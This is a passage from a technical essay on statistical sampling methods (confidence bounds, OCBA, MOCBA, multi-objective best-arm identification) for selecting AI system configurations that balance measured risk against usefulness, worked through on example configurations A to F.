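|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| E | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.24 | below 0.001 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |
| F | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The lenient rule passes C half the time although C's risk rate is well over the limit, and the strict rule fails B half the time although B's is below it. Only more runs or a safer configuration can reduce both errors at once. The evaluator needs about 2,200 risk runs of B to pass B 90% of the time while passing any configuration at or above the limit at most 1% of the time. Allowing a 5% chance of passing an unsafe configuration reduces this to about 1,400 runs.

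The e-cAPE algorithm has a single permitted error probability that covers both mistakes. An evaluator could split it unevenly, for example by allowing a 1% chance that any upper confidence bound is too low and a 9% chance that any lower bound is too high. The total would still be 10%, but the chance of passing an unsafe configuration would be at most 1%.

Zhao and Eckman leave both the risk limit and the confidence level to "the decision maker", as if there were only one. When a developer releases an AI system, a wrongful rejection harms the developer and its customers through delay and lost usefulness, while a wrongful pass may harm people who had no part in the decision. A developer that chose the acceptable probability of each error would therefore have an obvious reason to be lenient about wrongful passes.

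Whoever answers to the public for the risk, such as a regulator, could sensibly set the risk limit and the permitted chance of passing an unsafe configuration. The developer could then choose the chance of a safe configuration being rejected by deciding how many runs to pay for. Both would have to fix their numbers before seeing any results.

The permitted chance of a wrong pass should also apply to the whole list. If a developer submits 20 variants that are all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64% if their results are independent. Changing the permitted chance cannot make up for weak elicitation. If a test brought out only a third of F's dangerous behavior, F would almost certainly pass under a limit of 0.105 with enough runs.

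### Weights, exact or approximate

A limit treats all risk rates below it as equally good. Developers who care about further reductions can instead put a price on risk. If one point of risk is as bad as $w$ points of failure, each configuration has a single loss,

$$w\,g_1(s)+g_2(s),$$

and ordinary single-objective procedures such as OCBA can find the lowest.

Few people could name an exact $w$ with confidence, but many could give a range. *Simulation budget allocation with incomplete preference information* (Vesterinen, 2012), a student research project at Aalto University, shows how to use such a range. The difference between two configurations' losses changes linearly with $w$, so a configuration that has the lower loss at both ends of the range has the lower loss everywhere in between. The evaluator can therefore treat each configuration's losses at the two ends as two new objectives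 and apply MOCBA to them. With no information about preferences, this is ordinary MOCBA on the original scores, and with an exact weight it reduces to OCBA.

Suppose the developer is sure only that a point of risk is between one and five times as bad as a point of failure.

| Configuration | Loss at $w=1$ | Loss at $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.90 |
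| E | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| F | 0.43 | 1.43 |

A, B and C remain, while F is now worse than each of them at both weights. The evaluator no longer has to find out whether F is really more useful than C. Comparing C with E also becomes easier, because C's two small leads add up and don't have to be proven separately. Showing that C is ahead at both weights takes about 5,600 pairs of runs each for a 1% error, compared with 10,200 to show dominance on the original scores.

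The developer can save more by thinking harder about $w$. In the example, C is best for values of $w$ from about 0.13 to 2, B from 2 to 3, and A above 3, so knowing that $w$ is between 1 and 1.5 is enough to choose C.

Vesterinen tested the method on 15 designs, two of which remained under the stated range of weights. It did better than equal allocation at small budgets but worse at large ones. After 10,000 runs it found the right pair 93.6% of the time, while equal allocation was close to 100%. In some repetitions a critical design got no further runs however large the budget became. The simplified rule gave four designs 96% of the runs on average and guaranteed the others no minimum. Guaranteeing every configuration a small share of the runs would probably fix this problem. MOCBA also treats the two losses as independent, but they are strongly correlated because they come from the same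 runs, and the correlation gets stronger as the range of weights narrows.

### A few representatives, or the best on each test

The remaining alternative is to ask for a short list of fixed length. In its simplest form, the list contains the best configuration on each objective. *Optimal Multi-Objective Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Chen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) derives the smallest number of runs needed to find this list and gives an algorithm that comes as close to that number as desired when the permitted error probability is very small. The algorithm repeatedly solves a simple linear problem to choose the next configuration to run, and stops when the evidence for every winner over every challenger is strong enough. Each update took 10 milliseconds in the paper's tests, compared with 41 to 184 milliseconds for an adapted version of Track-and-Stop.

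This is a poor target for risk and usefulness. The winners in the example are A, the least useful configuration, and F, the most dangerous one. Finding them takes about 10,000 runs at a 1% error for each comparison, and more than 8,000 of those runs are needed to show that F is more useful than C.

With more objectives, finding the best candidate under a stated preference can take more runs than finding the whole Pareto set. Chen and colleagues describe two candidates with scores of (100, 0, 50) and (0, 100, 50 + ε), where higher is better. Each is far ahead on one score, so a few runs are enough to show that both belong to the Pareto set, but finding the winner on the third score takes a number of runs proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

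Xue and colleagues avoid such near-ties by asking for a list of $L$ representatives that together serve all the objectives well. For each objective, they measure how far the best configuration on the list falls short of the best overall, then multiply this shortfall by a weight. A list's score is its largest weighted shortfall, and the best list has the lowest score. Their elimination algorithm starts with every possible list of length $L$. It drops a list once the lowest score plausible for it, given the data, is higher than the highest score plausible for some other list. It stops running a configuration that is on no remaining list and can't be the best on any objective.

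With one representative and equal weights, the answer in the example is C, with a worst shortfall of 0.08. E is still nearly tied with it, at 0.09. If risk counts five times as much, B narrowly beats A. With two representatives, the answer is again A and F, because each has no shortfall on its own objective. The method therefore makes little sense with two objectives, but it could suit a developer with many, such as separate failure rates for coding, office work and medical questions.

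The closest published case to such a problem uses census records. Xue and colleagues took three types of classifier at four decision thresholds each, scored the 12 candidates on accuracy for 15 demographic groups, and looked for the best two. Their algorithm found the right pair in all 100 repetitions. It used about half as many runs as a version that kept sampling every candidate, and about a third as many as finding the best candidate for each group first. Neighboring thresholds were nearly tied on several groups, as neighboring safeguard settings might be, but those ties didn't affect which pair was best.

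The number of possible lists limits this approach. Twelve candidates make 66 pairs, but 100 candidates make about 75 million lists of five. When there are many candidates, the researchers offer a faster method that gives up some precision and may return more than the $L$ representatives requested, up to about $L(1+\ln M)$ for $M$ objectives.
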